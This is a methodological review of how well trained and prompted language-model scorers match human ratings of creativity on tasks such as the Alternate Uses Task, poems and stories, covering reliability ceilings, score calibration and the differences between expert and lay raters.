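| | German | 95% prediction interval | English translation | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocsai | .66 | .48 to .84 | .60 | .29 to .90 |
| GPT-4 | .55 | .32 to .79 | .54 | .34 to .74 |
| CLAUS | .46 | .36 to .55 | .47 | .24 to .71 |

Ocsai agreed best with the human raters, but its correlation of .66 (44% shared variance) is below the .754 (57%) that its developer reports for German. The comparison is rough, since the developer's figure is for version 1.5, which had a different base model, and he calculated it differently. Still, one would expect agreement to drop when a model is tested on other people's datasets instead of its developers' own.

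Prediction intervals matter more than averages to someone planning a study, because they estimate where the correlation in a new study is likely to fall. For Ocsai on German responses, the average correlation is .66 and the standard deviation between studies is about .09, so the 95% prediction interval runs from about .48 to .84. Ocsai's scores would share 23% of their variance with the human ratings at the low end and 71% at the high end. A researcher can't tell where in this range a new dataset will fall without having people rate some of the responses.

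In the eight studies themselves, Ocsai's correlations ranged from .52 in Study 7 to .79 in Study 6. They varied even more between objects:

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Ocsai | .43 (car tyres, Study 7) | .91 (brick, Study 6) |
| GPT-4 | .20 (car tyres, Study 7) | .84 (pen, Study 6) |
| CLAUS | .26 (towel, Study 1) | .66 (spoon, Study 4) |

Ocsai reached .65 or more for 14 of the 27 combinations, and GPT-4 did so for six. CLAUS reached even .60 for only four. All three models did well on the spoon, but none did well on the book.

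Saretzki and colleagues suggest several reasons without testing them. One is that some objects draw a wider range of ideas, which raises the correlation even if the scorer is no more accurate. Suppose a scorer's errors have a variance of 0.3 and are unrelated to its predictions. If the human ratings have a variance of 1, the correlation is √(1 − 0.3/1) = .84. If the ideas are more alike and the ratings have a variance of only 0.5, the correlation falls to √(1 − 0.3/0.5) = .63.

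However, a narrow range of ideas does not by itself explain the Study 7 result well. It should also have reduced agreement among the human raters, yet the ICC in Study 7 was .808, almost the same as the .813 in Study 6, and both studies had six raters. Something about the objects, the participants or the rating instructions in Study 7 must have made scoring harder for the models without affecting the human raters in the same way.

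Translating the responses hardly changed the average for GPT-4 or CLAUS and lowered it for Ocsai. A student who checked 1,000 of the translations found only 2.4% inappropriate. But the scores depended on the language more than these averages suggest. GPT-4's scores for the German and English versions of the same responses correlated at .81, Ocsai's at .72 and CLAUS's at only .54. CLAUS's scores for the German text correlated slightly more with Ocsai's scores for the same text (.57) than with its own scores for the translation. This is a weak result for CLAUS, which its developers trained on 12 languages so that researchers would not need to translate.

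An earlier study in Polish also found little benefit from translation. In *Lost in Translation?*, Zielińska, Organisciak and colleagues (2023) tested the first Ocsai on more than 6,000 Polish ideas about a brick, a can and a rope, taken from two studies of 195 and 404 people. Ocsai had been trained only on English data, so both the language and the studies were new to it. According to Saretzki and colleagues, the correlations for single responses ranged from .42 to .72, similar to the German range.

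### How noisy ratings limit the correlation

No scorer could reach a correlation of 1 with these ratings, because the ratings contain noise that it has no way to predict. Classical test theory gives the limit:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of human scores × reliability of machine scores)

The ICC of a panel's average is an estimate of its reliability. The true *r* can't exceed 1, so the highest correlation to expect is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In Saretzki and colleagues' Study 1, three raters had an ICC of .786. If a machine always gave the same response the same score, its reliability would be 1 and the ceiling would be

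√(.786 × 1) = .887

If its reliability were .90, the ceiling would be √(.786 × .90) = .84. Machine scores can contain some noise too. Saretzki and colleagues noticed that scores could change over time and with the number of responses submitted together, so they had GPT-4 score each response separately.

Study 1 had the lowest ICC of the eight and therefore the lowest ceiling, .887, but Ocsai's overall correlation of .66 is still far below it. Dividing .66 by .887 gives .74, a generous estimate of what Ocsai's correlation would be if the human ratings had no noise. Noise therefore explains only part of the disagreement.

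The scorer for scientific ideas came much closer to its ceiling. Goecke and colleagues estimated the reliability of their human scores at .742, which gives a ceiling of .861, and their scorer's correlation of .80 is 93% of that. The ceiling is higher than the reliability because a machine that adds no noise can agree with a panel's average better than a second, equally noisy panel would. If the reliability is .80, for example, the ceiling is √.80, or .89. Goecke and colleagues also mention an argument that .80 is about the highest correlation possible for single responses, because reliability among human raters rarely exceeds it, but that argument treats the reliability itself as the ceiling.

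A bias that all the raters share, such as a preference for long responses, counts as signal in this formula, so a scorer has to reproduce it to reach the ceiling.

The same formula can estimate how well one more human rater would do. An ICC of .786 for three raters corresponds to a reliability of about .55 for one. If a fourth, equally reliable rater joined Study 1, their scores should correlate with the average of the other three at about √(.55 × .786) = .66. Individual raters in the six-person panels of Studies 6 and 7 were less reliable, at roughly .41 or .42, and a seventh rater's scores should correlate with the panel average at about .58. Ocsai's correlation was much higher than this in Study 6, at .79, and slightly lower in Study 7, at .52.

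Saretzki and colleagues made a similar comparison directly in the five studies with at least three raters. They treated each model as another rater on the panel and calculated every rater's correlation with the panel's total score. The table shows how many times each model was the weakest rater, the best, or neither when scoring the original German.

| | Weakest | Neither | Best | Mean correlation with total |
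|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocsai | 1 | 2 | 2 | .80 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | .74 |
| CLAUS | 4 | 1 | 0 | .66 |

The human raters' mean was .74. These correlations are higher than those with the human average, probably because each rater's own scores count towards the total, but that raises the correlations for both people and models.

Saretzki and colleagues conclude that Ocsai was at least as discerning as the human raters in 80% of cases, or four of five studies. In two of those four, Ocsai was neither best nor weakest, a result that a model can achieve by beating just one person on a panel of six. The means are better evidence. They place Ocsai ahead of the typical rater and GPT-4 level with one, though the models had the advantage of a finer scale than the raters' five points. On the translated responses, Ocsai was never the best rater and its mean fell to .71. The researchers conclude that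 a model could replace one rater on a panel, but that a single model is probably about as unreliable as a single person.

### From single ideas to people

Most psychologists who use the AUT want to compare people, and trained scorers can agree with human raters much more closely about people than about individual responses. In this invented example, three people each give three responses.

| | Human scores | Machine scores | Human mean | Machine mean |
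|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Carla | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 5, 3 | 4 | 4 |

The correlation is .37 across the nine responses but 1 across the three people, because the machine's errors cancel out within each person's list. This is why Luchini and colleagues call response-level agreement the stricter test. It is also more relevant for finding good ideas, since the machine gives Ben's worst idea his highest score and Carla's best idea her lowest.

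Averaging a person's scores doesn't remove errors that recur across their responses. If a scorer overrates long responses, a test-taker who always writes long ones will have an average that is too high.

The strongest person-level evidence comes from Zielińska and colleagues. In their larger study, they used the scores for all three objects to estimate the correlation between people's originality as judged by Ocsai and as judged by human raters. The estimates were .96 and .98 for two versions of Ocsai. These are latent correlations, meaning that the statistical model removed measurement error. They estimate the "true *r*" in the formula above, so they are not directly comparable with Saretzki and colleagues' .66. The averages a researcher would calculate from a few responses per person still contain measurement error and would normally agree less well.

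In the Polish data, Ocsai also reproduced two patterns from the human ratings: the change in originality over the course of a person's list, and the difference between people told to be fluent and people told to be creative. For a psychologist comparing instructions, agreement on these patterns may matter more than the score of any particular idea.

### Combining scores and predicting other measures

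*Investigation of response aggregation methods in divergent thinking assessments* (Saretzki, Andrae and colleagues) describes the sum and the average as the traditional ways to combine a person's scores. Max-3 scoring instead uses only the person's three highest-scoring ideas. Suppose Nora has three ideas that each score 4, and Omar has three ideas that score 4 and four that score 1. Omar has the higher sum, Nora has the higher average, and they tie under max-3 scoring.

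| | Sum | Average | Average of the best three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 12 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Omar | 16 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

Omar's four dull ideas raise his total score but lower his average. Max-3 scoring gives the two people the same score. It resembles top-two scoring, except that it uses the three highest-scoring ideas instead of letting people choose which of their ideas count. This makes it sensitive to errors at the top of the scale, because an idea that a scorer overrates is more likely to be among the three. Someone with a long list also has more chances to benefit from such an error.

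Agreement with human raters can't show which method is best, or whether a model's scores are better than the raters'. If a model correctly gave a high score to an original response that the raters had underrated, its correlation with them would go down. Researchers can instead check how well each set of scores predicts something outside the test, such as creative behaviour or achievement.

*Investigating the Validity Evidence of Automated Scoring Methods for Divergent Thinking Assessments* compares human ratings with scores from five models (Ocsai, CLAUS, GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5) for 300 people who each did five alternate uses tasks. The general-purpose models predicted outside criteria as well as human ratings did or slightly better, especially with max-3 scoring.

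This is encouraging for automated scoring, and it suggests that the scorer with the highest correlation with human raters isn't always the most useful. In the German data, Ocsai's scores agreed with the raters' better than GPT-4's did, but the favourable result here is for the general-purpose models. Their slight advantage over people needs more support because it could be chance. With 300 participants, a correlation of .30 has a 95% margin of error of about ±.10, although the margin for the difference between two scoring methods should be smaller, since both score the same people.

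### Clustered scores and shifted levels

Correlation doesn't depend on the average or spread of the scores, so a model's scores can correlate perfectly with human ratings and still lead to different selections when the same cutoff is applied to both. Suppose human raters give 95 responses a 2 and five responses a 5, while a model gives the same 95 a 3.0 and the same five a 3.5. A cutoff of 4 would select five responses using the human scores and none using the model's. A cutoff of 2.5 would select five using the human scores and all 100 using the model's.

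Domanti and colleagues found something similar in real data. They collected 1,265 uses for a shoe or a fork from Italian students and 3,548 from ChatGPT. Their two human raters gave 94% of all the responses a score of 2.0, whereas Ocsai gave 60% of them a 3.0. On the students' responses, Ocsai's scores correlated with the human ones at .59, which is respectable but doesn't reflect the difference in level. With ChatGPT's responses included, the correlation was only .28. Because so many of the human ratings were tied, the correlation also depends heavily on the few responses that the raters scored differently, and these ratings can't be used to check whether Ocsai put the rest in a sensible order.

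The gap also affected students' averages. Domanti and colleagues split the students into a more original and a less original half, using each scorer's own results. The more original half averaged 2.11 under the human raters, which was lower than the less original half's average under Ocsai (2.62) or CLAUS (2.96).

Subtracting a fixed amount from Ocsai's scores wouldn't recalibrate it everywhere, because the score it gives most often changes. It gave exactly 2.3 to 38% of Saretzki and colleagues' German responses, but when the same version scored English translations of them, 94% of the scores were exactly 1, 2 or 3. Open Creativity Scoring describes 3 as the median of its scale, but most of the German responses scored below that. Ocsai also gave consistently lower scores to uses for bricks and knives than to uses for other objects. Saretzki and colleagues' analysis corrected for this, but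 someone who compares raw scores would underestimate the creativity of people who were asked about bricks.

Prompted models' ratings also cluster around a few values. Saretzki and colleagues asked GPT-4 for ratings from 10 to 50 to get finer distinctions, but it mostly used six values, including 10, 20 and 30. In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (2025), two models prompted with examples reached correlations of .74 and .76 with human ratings, but they gave most responses a 2 and rarely gave a 5.

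Trained scorers are least accurate for the most and least creative ideas. In DiStefano and colleagues' study of metaphors, RoBERTa's average error was 0.68 standard deviations of the human ratings for metaphors within two standard deviations of the mean, and 1.16 for those further out. For the unfamiliar "messy room" prompt, the error at the extremes rose to 1.32. The models tended to underrate the most creative metaphors and overrate the least creative ones, as expected from training that minimises squared error. Luchini and colleagues also found larger errors at both extremes for stories, and note that human judges, too, tend to disagree most about highly creative work.

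## Can a general language model score as well without such training?

General models sometimes score as well as trained ones. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, agreed with human raters better than Ocsai did on ideas from schoolchildren, but the older GPT-4 agreed with them less well than Ocsai did on the German responses. Four models from 2026, given a plain instruction to score AUT responses, matched human scores far less closely than a small model fine-tuned on ratings. Results depend heavily on the prompt, and the direct comparisons with Ocsai and CLAUS mostly involve models from 2024 or earlier.

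### Writing the prompt

The shortest prompt is a single sentence that asks how original a use for an object is on a scale from 1 to 5, and then gives the response. *Assessing Creativity Across Multi-Step Intervention Using Generative AI Models* (Hadas and Hershkovitz, 2025) reproduces this prompt, which Ocsai's developers used with a model that had not been fine-tuned. The developers fine-tuned Ocsai on the same sentence, with the human score added to each example. A trained scorer and a prompted model can therefore receive the same text and differ only in whether human ratings have changed the parameters.

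That sentence doesn't define originality, describe what a 2 looks like or identify who wrote the ideas. Longer prompts can supply these details. Domanti and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same instructions as their two human raters, including the three qualities of uncommonness, remoteness and cleverness. A few rated responses in the prompt can also show the model how severely the panel scored, without any change to the model's parameters. But in *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, GPT-4o-mini's scores bunched at 2 with or without such examples.

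Researchers also have to decide how many responses to send at once. If the instructions run to 150 words, scoring 575 responses one at a time means sending about 86,000 words of instructions. Batches of 100 take six requests and 900 words. A batch also gives the model useful evidence of how common an idea is, because it includes other people's responses. But a response's score may then depend on the others in its batch, which is why Saretzki and colleagues had GPT-4 score each response separately. When Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) rated overall creativity in *Breaking Homogeneity*, they instead shuffled the responses into new batches for each of five rounds and averaged the results.

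Averaging repeated runs also helps because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A setting called temperature controls how much its answers vary. Near 0, the model almost always gives its most probable answer, while at 1 it gives each answer about as often as its probability implies. With the invented probabilities for the heated brick, whose weighted average was 3.6, the model would almost always answer 4 near temperature 0. At temperature 1, its answers would have a standard deviation of 1.07, compared with 0.53 for the average of four runs. Averaging gives finer scores than a single whole number, but four runs cost four times as much as one.

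### GPT-4o and Ocsai on children's ideas

The best result for a prompted model against Ocsai comes from Hadas, Avital-Lev and Hershkovitz (2025), in *Validating AI-Based Scoring of Divergent Thinking in Elementary School Children*. They tested 106 third- and fourth-grade pupils at one Israeli school and analysed the 575 uses the children gave for a chair, machine-translated from Hebrew into English. Their prompt told GPT-4o to act as an expert in childhood creativity and judge the ideas by the standards of that age group. A score of 1 meant almost every child would think of the idea first, and a 5 meant very few would think of it at all. GPT-4o scored the responses in batches of 100, and the researchers averaged four runs.

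Three creativity researchers independently rated a random 100 of the responses. GPT-4o's scores correlated with their average at .75 and Ocsai's at .56. The 95% confidence intervals are about .65 to .82 for GPT-4o and .41 to .68 for Ocsai. The intervals overlap slightly, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, especially since both models rated the same responses.

The human ratings are a weak point. The three raters' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only .28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa is a harsh measure here because it treats a 4 and a 5 as disagreeing just as much as a 1 and a 5. The panel's average was probably more reliable than the kappa suggests, because by the ceiling formula in the previous section, a scorer should reach .75 only if the human scores have a reliability of at least .75², or .56.

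One possible reason GPT-4o did better is that Ocsai's training data came from adults, as Hadas and colleagues note. GPT-4o also had the children's age and up to 99 other responses from the same batch, which Ocsai lacked. Information about which ideas are ordinary for a nine-year-old would have raised the correlation, while simply scoring children more generously would not have. The study didn't test these differences separately, and it didn't include a scorer trained on children's responses, which might have done just as well.

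GPT-4o could also score flexibility, which Ocsai does not score. It sorted all the responses into 15 to 20 categories of its own making under one prompt and assigned each response to a category under another. The number of categories per child correlated at .90 with the number under the human raters' scheme. Some of that agreement probably reflects fluency, which is closely tied to flexibility under almost any scheme.

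### A 2026 model beside two human raters

Moon and colleagues needed an automatic judge for an experiment on making AI-written ideas more varied, so they first tested one on human-written responses. They chose Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The test used 139 valid AUT responses that two people had rated for originality in an earlier study. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rank orders, and the share of responses for which the two scores differed by at most one point.

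| | Spearman correlation | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Model and rater 1 | .553 | 88% |
| Model and rater 2 | .599 | 94% |
| Model and the raters' mean | .635 | 88% |
| Rater 1 and rater 2 | .669 | 99% |

Moon and colleagues compare .635, the model's correlation with the mean of two raters, to .669, the correlation between the raters, and conclude that the model reaches 95% of the human level. This overstates the model's performance, because the mean of two raters is less noisy than either rater alone. It is fairer to compare .669 with the model's correlations with each rater, .553 and .599. Alternatively, a third rater as reliable as the first two should correlate with their mean at about √(.669 × .80) = .73, compared with the model's .635. The model ranks ideas usefully but not quite as well as another trained rater would. It did worse on surprise, where its correlation with the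 mean was .566 and the correlation between the two raters was .842.

When the researchers added eight responses coded as invalid, the model's correlation for originality fell from .635 to .555, while the human correlation fell only to .642.

### Deciding which responses count

Scoring includes rejecting invalid answers, which human raters also find hard. In *ChatGPT as a Competent Enough Judge in Validating Responses*, Kucwaj and Kroczek had 50 people list uses for a paperclip, a rubber band and a newspaper. Six students and GPT-4o then decided which of the 1,245 responses were valid, using the same five criteria. A use had to draw on the object's own properties, be physically possible, be specific, need little modification of the object and serve some purpose. For the rubber band, "slingshot" is valid but "weapon" is too vague.

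The students accepted 83% of responses on average, but all six agreed on only 58%. The more students accepted a response, the more likely GPT-4o was to accept it. According to the fitted line, it would accept 14% of the responses that no student accepted and 89% of those that all six did. The number of students who accepted a response explained 21.5% of the variance in GPT-4o's decisions, equivalent to a correlation of about .46. The correlation could not have been high, because a yes-or-no decision can't very closely match a count that runs from zero to six.

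The title's "competent enough" still claims more than the evidence supports. GPT-4o would discard about one in ten of the responses that every student thought valid. A rule that accepted everything would match the average student's decision 83% of the time. Kucwaj and Kroczek also didn't calculate how well each student agreed with the other five, which is the comparison needed to show that GPT-4o could take a student's place. It would be safer to have GPT-4o flag doubtful responses for a person to check.

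### Gathering evidence before scoring

If one prompt asks a model to analyse a response and score it, the model may give a score that its analysis doesn't support. In *Decoupled Analysis-Judging*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) split these steps between two models. Their system, CreaEval, is designed for long creative problem-solving exercises. One model reads the response and writes structured notes on each quality to be scored. The other assigns scores using the notes and the scoring rules, without seeing the response.

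Wang and colleagues also tried CreaEval on the AUT, with gpt-5.4, gemini-3.1-pro, deepseek-v4-pro and qwen3.6-plus as judges. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

QWK = 1 − (mean squared difference between paired scores) / (mean squared difference if the scores were paired at random)

Unlike a correlation, QWK falls when one scorer tends to give higher scores than the other. Raters A and B from the first section, whose scores correlated perfectly but always differed by one point, have a QWK of 1 − 1/3.5 = .71.

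| Method | QWK for AUT originality |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, then a score | .22 |
| Plain request for a score | .27 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned on ratings | .69 |
| CreaEval | .74 |

Simply asking a recent model for scores gave a poor result, .27, and asking it to reason first didn't help. Some of the gap to the fine-tuned model may reflect the overall level of the scores rather than the order in which they rank the responses, since a model can learn how severe the raters are from training but not from a plain prompt. The fine-tuned model also had the advantage of training on 70% of the same dataset before being tested on the rest.

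Without any training, CreaEval did slightly better than the fine-tuned model, but Wang and colleagues don't mark the difference as statistically significant or give the number of AUT responses. Its advantage was clearer on the long exercises, where it reached .64 and the fine-tuned model .47. The fine-tuned model had only about 140 of that dataset's 200 answers to learn from. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model on CreaEval's notes instead of the raw answers, it reached .63. Good notes evidently matter a great deal for an answer several pages long. A response such as "door stop" offers less to take notes on, and describing it as a common use is almost the same as scoring it.

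The four judges gave very similar scores under CreaEval, which Wang and colleagues present as a strength. But all four read the same notes, so a mistake in the notes reaches every judge. In one exercise, the notes already listed each idea's category, so the judges only had to count the categories to score flexibility, and their scores were identical.

### Leniency and bunched scores

Prompted models often give higher scores than people do. In the long exercises, plain prompts produced mostly high originality scores, while CreaEval's scores were closer to the human distribution. In Domanti and colleagues' study, GPT-4o gave the less original half of the students an average of 2.37 and the more original half 3.07, while the human raters gave them 1.96 and 2.11. Ocsai also scored higher than that panel, so training a model on other people's ratings doesn't ensure that it will match a severe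 panel.

A researcher can easily correct a constant leniency by using a sample of human ratings to fit a straight line that converts machine scores to the panel's scale, though the line may differ between objects. Bunching is harder to correct, because no conversion can separate two responses that got the same score. When Domanti and colleagues asked GPT-4o for numbers from 10 to 50, no single score went to more than 20% of the responses, so its scores bunched far less than Ocsai's. But a wider spread is useful only if it reflects real differences between ideas, because random errors also spread scores out.

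### Cost and reproducibility

A prompted model's great practical advantage is that it needs no rated responses to start scoring. Goecke and colleagues spent $1,200 on raters before they could train their scorer. This saving matters less for the AUT, since Ocsai and CLAUS already exist, than for a new task or a quality such as flexibility. Both kinds of scorer still need to be checked against human ratings. With 200 rated responses, an observed correlation of .60 has a 95% confidence interval from about .50 to .68, which is narrow enough to rule out a bad scorer but not to choose between two good ones.

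Elaborate prompting offsets some of the saving. On the long exercises, CreaEval typically took 173 seconds and used 43,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per answer, compared with 30 seconds and 13,000 tokens for a plain request. AUT responses would need far less time and far fewer tokens, but two models would still have to process each one.

Results from commercial models are also hard to reproduce. A company can withdraw a model or update it under the same name, and a prompt that worked well may work less well on the successor. Kucwaj and Kroczek took unusual care to keep their scoring consistent. They used a dated version, GPT-4o-2024-08-06, set the temperature to 0.1, fixed the seed that governs the model's random choices and took a majority vote over three runs. They also warn that a newer version may do worse on a particular task. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation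 of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, recommend that every study report the full prompt, the model version and the temperature.

Even then, researchers may be unable to repeat the scoring once the company retires the model. Trained scorers can have the same problem. Ocsai, for example, runs on OpenAI's models. The safest choice for a study that will run for years is an open-weight model, trained or prompted, because the laboratory can keep its own copy.

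### Where ratings still help

Training on ratings has the clearest advantage when scores must match a particular panel's level and the developer has plenty of that panel's ratings for the same objects. Wang and colleagues' test, with its gap between .27 and .69, was such a case. Ocsai's lead over GPT-4 in German suggests that the benefit can carry over to other people's data, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its result is weak evidence of how a current model would do. GPT-4o already did better than Ocsai on the children's responses, though that comparison covered only one object and 100 ratings.

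Huang and colleagues searched for studies up to June 2026 and found that they mostly concerned older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 2). Neither of the two studies of 2026 models, by Moon's group and Wang's, ran Ocsai or CLAUS on the same responses. It is therefore still unknown whether a well-prompted 2026 model would beat Ocsai 2 on a new dataset rated by an unfamiliar panel.

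## Does a trained scorer reproduce the judgement of experts or of lay people?

A trained scorer reproduces the judgement of the people who rated its training data, who for most scorers were students or people recruited online. Whether experts would give similar scores depends on the task. Trained and untrained raters ranked people's uses for a brick similarly, but published poets and students disagreed so much about poems that a scorer trained on one group's ratings might hardly predict the other's.

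Papers on automated scoring often use only the term "human raters", which can mean any of three groups. Domain experts work in the field of the product they judge, as poets do when they judge poems. Trained raters have practised with a scale and guidelines, and are usually students or research assistants, like the two students who rated the responses in Domanti and colleagues' study. Lay raters get instructions but no training. Researchers use these labels loosely. Two of the studies below use "expert" for online workers with science or engineering degrees and for psychology students with some experience of creative writing. The review *Beyond New and Appropriate* (Kaufman and Baer, 2012) uses "quasi-experts" for people between novices and experts, and concludes that novices may be poor judges of creative work and that quasi-experts may be a workable compromise.

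### Simple ideas

Thinking of uses for a brick takes no special knowledge, and Hass and colleagues argue that rating those uses takes none either. They also see a risk in using a laboratory's own assistants as raters, because the assistants may have picked up a particular researcher's view of creativity. Their results support the use of lay raters fairly well, since participants' average scores on the brick task from lay and trained raters correlated at .80.

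Individual lay raters can be very noisy, however. In *Creativity in temporal social networks* (2019), an experiment on how peers influence people's ideas, at least four workers from Mechanical Turk rated the novelty of each idea, and the average ICC was only .32. In *An Experimental Approach to Investigate the Involvement of Cognitive Load*, three judges rated AUT ideas and had an ICC of .85. The Spearman–Brown formula makes panels of different sizes comparable:

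reliability of k raters = k × r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]

The reliability of a single rater, r₁, is about .10 for the Mechanical Turk workers and .66 for the three judges. Training may not explain the whole gap, because the two studies used different ideas and instructions.

A large panel can make up for noisy raters. By the same formula, the average of 36 raters with a reliability of .10 each would have a reliability of .81. But a reliable average shows only that another panel of the same kind would give similar scores.

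### Poems, collages and product ideas

Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, show how much a reliable lay panel's ratings can differ from those of experts. They had 205 college students write very short poems about science fiction, in a form derived from haiku. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems' creativity, using their own sense of what is creative.

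| | Poets | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 3.09 | 4.47 |
| Reliability of the whole panel | .83 | .94 |
| Reliability with ten raters | .80 | .58 |

The students' and poets' average ratings of the poems correlated at only .216, which is less than 5% shared variance. Noise explains very little of the disagreement, since dividing by √(.832 × .935), as in the ceiling formula, raises the correlation only to .24. The students as a group had a stable opinion of the poems, but it was mostly unrelated to the poets' opinion. The difference in mean ratings is less certain, because the students' highest average rating is given as 6.88 on a scale that supposedly ended at 6.

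Poems seem to be an extreme case, since expert and novice ratings of short fiction by students have correlated at .71. Kaufman and colleagues also describe an early test of the CAT in which artists, art teachers and psychologists judged collages by 22 girls. The artists' ratings correlated at .65 with the art teachers' and at .44 with the psychologists'. This fits the idea that raters agree less when their expertise differs more, but with 22 collages the 95% confidence interval for the .44 correlation runs from about .02 to .73.

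Experts don't always agree with one another either. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four people with five to ten years' experience in innovation management or industrial design rated teams' proposals, and their averaged ratings had an ICC of .44. By the Spearman–Brown formula, one expert's ratings would have a reliability of about .16, little better than the Mechanical Turk workers'. Averages this noisy can still be good enough for comparing randomly assigned groups of teams, because the noise widens the margin of error without favouring either group, but they would be a poor basis for choosing the best proposal.

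Other studies found similar disagreements. In *Automatic Creativity Measurement in Scratch Programs Across Modalities* (2022), experts judged projects in Scratch, a programming language for beginners. One expert ranked a project's code first and another ranked it sixteenth, although two of the experts ranked all the projects' code in nearly the same order. *How Do Hackathons Foster Creativity?* (2025) had two experienced organisers and judges of hackathons rate the novelty of 30 projects. The agreement between them, measured by kappa, was .18, while the agreement between one of them and Llama, an open-weight language model, was .42. These figures are rough because there were so few projects, but they show why a developer who reports agreement with "an expert" should also report how well that expert agrees with others.

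### Who rated the training data

Few developers have trained a scorer on experts' ratings. One exception is a scorer of college admissions essays that Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026) used in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*.

| Scorer | Task | Raters of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ocsai (first version) | AUT | The panels behind nine datasets |
| CLAUS | AUT | Panels from studies in 12 languages, with a single rater for Arabic |
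| Sun and colleagues' classifier | AUT | Trained psychology students |
| Goecke and colleagues' scorer | Scientific ideas | 40 people recruited on Prolific |
| AuDrA | Drawings | 50 trained undergraduates |
| CPS-AI | Everyday problems | Panels of two to four trained raters |
| Essay scorer | Admissions essays | 22 creativity researchers |

A trained scorer learns both its raters' shared preferences and the effects of their instructions, such as whether to reward humour or ignore poor drawing skills. When a developer pools ratings from several panels, the scorer learns a blend that may not match any one panel's judgement.

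Patterson and colleagues tested AuDrA against both its original pool of raters and new panels. On held-out drawings, its scores correlated at .80 with ratings from the undergraduate pool that had rated its training drawings. On two further sets from the same drawing task, each rated by a new panel, the correlations were .76 and .65. Noisy ratings can't explain the lower figure, because that panel had an ICC of .90, which allows a correlation of up to .95. The panel with the higher correlation had an ICC of only .73. The drawings were also new, so the drop can't be attributed to the raters alone. Still, a scorer can agree less well with a new panel even when the panel's members agree closely with each other.

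The essay scorer is a version of GPT-4.1-mini fine-tuned to predict the creativity ratings that the 22 researchers gave to 370 essays. Applicants wrote all the essays before ChatGPT came out, and at least three researchers rated each one. On 111 held-out essays, the scorer's predictions correlated at .82 with the average expert rating (95% confidence interval about .75 to .87). This is good evidence that a model can learn what creativity researchers value in an essay. It doesn't show whether admissions officers or professional writers value the same things, since expertise in creativity research is different from expertise in personal essays.

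Moon, Johnson and colleagues also provide a check on whether a scorer leads to the same research finding as human raters. They measured how far each human response was from the usual clusters of AI-written responses, then tested whether this distance predicted originality.

| | With human ratings | With the trained scorer |
|---|---|---|
| AUT, compared with one model's ideas | .03 | .01 |
| AUT (brick), compared with ideas from 66 models | .17 | .16 |
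| Advice on an everyday problem | .20 | .17 |

These are standardised regression coefficients. In every row, a researcher would draw the same conclusion from the automated scores as from the human ratings. However, the AUT comparison is probably not independent, because the responses seem to come from the multilingual study that supplied most of CLAUS's training data.

Expert ratings can be biased too. *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* (Moon, Kushlev and colleagues), the study for which the essay scorer was developed, found that raters judged essays written after ChatGPT's release to be more creative, even though their ideas had become more alike. The later essays were rated higher because their wording was more varied. If the 22 researchers also tended to reward varied wording, the scorer has learned to do the same.

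### What each group rewards

Two scorers can give similar scores for different reasons. In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, Laverghetta and colleagues asked 72 people to rate solutions to science and engineering problems for originality, and separately for uncommonness, remoteness and cleverness. The raters were Prolific workers with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, though the paper calls them experts. Some first saw example solutions with ratings. Those who saw no examples emphasised uncommonness more when they explained their scores and used more comparative language. Laverghetta and colleagues suggest that they were comparing the solutions with ideas from memory.

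Two language models did the same task, and their originality scores followed uncommonness and remoteness most closely. Giving them rated examples made their scores more accurate, but it also made uncommonness, remoteness and cleverness almost indistinguishable from originality, with correlations of up to .99. At .99, a cleverness score shares 98% of its variance with the originality score, so asking for it adds almost no information.

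Laverghetta and colleagues judged accuracy against scores from another panel, whose members had training in engineering. The Prolific workers' ratings correlated with that panel's at .44 to .47, and the models' ratings at .60 to .76. The models therefore predicted the panel's scores better than the workers did, even though the workers also had technical training. The models may have done better partly because people's ratings are noisier. They also barely separated the three qualities, so their higher correlations don't show that they judged ideas the way the panel did.

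Differences between groups of raters can also reverse a study's main result, as they did in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024). Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas collected stories of about five sentences from 60 people and 60 language models, and kept 431. Two graduate psychology students with creative-writing experience served as the experts. Ninety-six lay raters judged 273 of the stories, with five ratings per story, and Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 judged them all. The table gives the average creativity ratings on a five-point scale and how often each group correctly guessed whether a person or a model had written a story.

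| | Human stories | AI stories | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "experts" | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
| Lay raters | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
| Three language models | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

The experts rated the human stories 1.25 points higher than the AI stories, while the lay raters preferred the AI stories by about as much. The models' ratings agreed closely (ICCs from .86 to .94), but they favored the AI stories, as the lay ratings did. A scorer trained on the experts' ratings would probably have scored the human stories higher, and one trained on the lay ratings would probably have scored the AI stories higher. Either could have been reported as correlating highly with "human raters".

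Ismayilzada and colleagues think the lay raters and the models were impressed by complex language. In their regressions, the number of different words in a story predicted higher ratings from both groups. The experts instead gave higher ratings to stories whose content differed more from other stories on the same words. But these regressions combined human and AI stories. The AI stories used more words and resembled one another more, so any group that preferred them, for whatever reason, would appear to reward vocabulary and penalise unusual content. Separate regressions for human and AI stories would be a better test.

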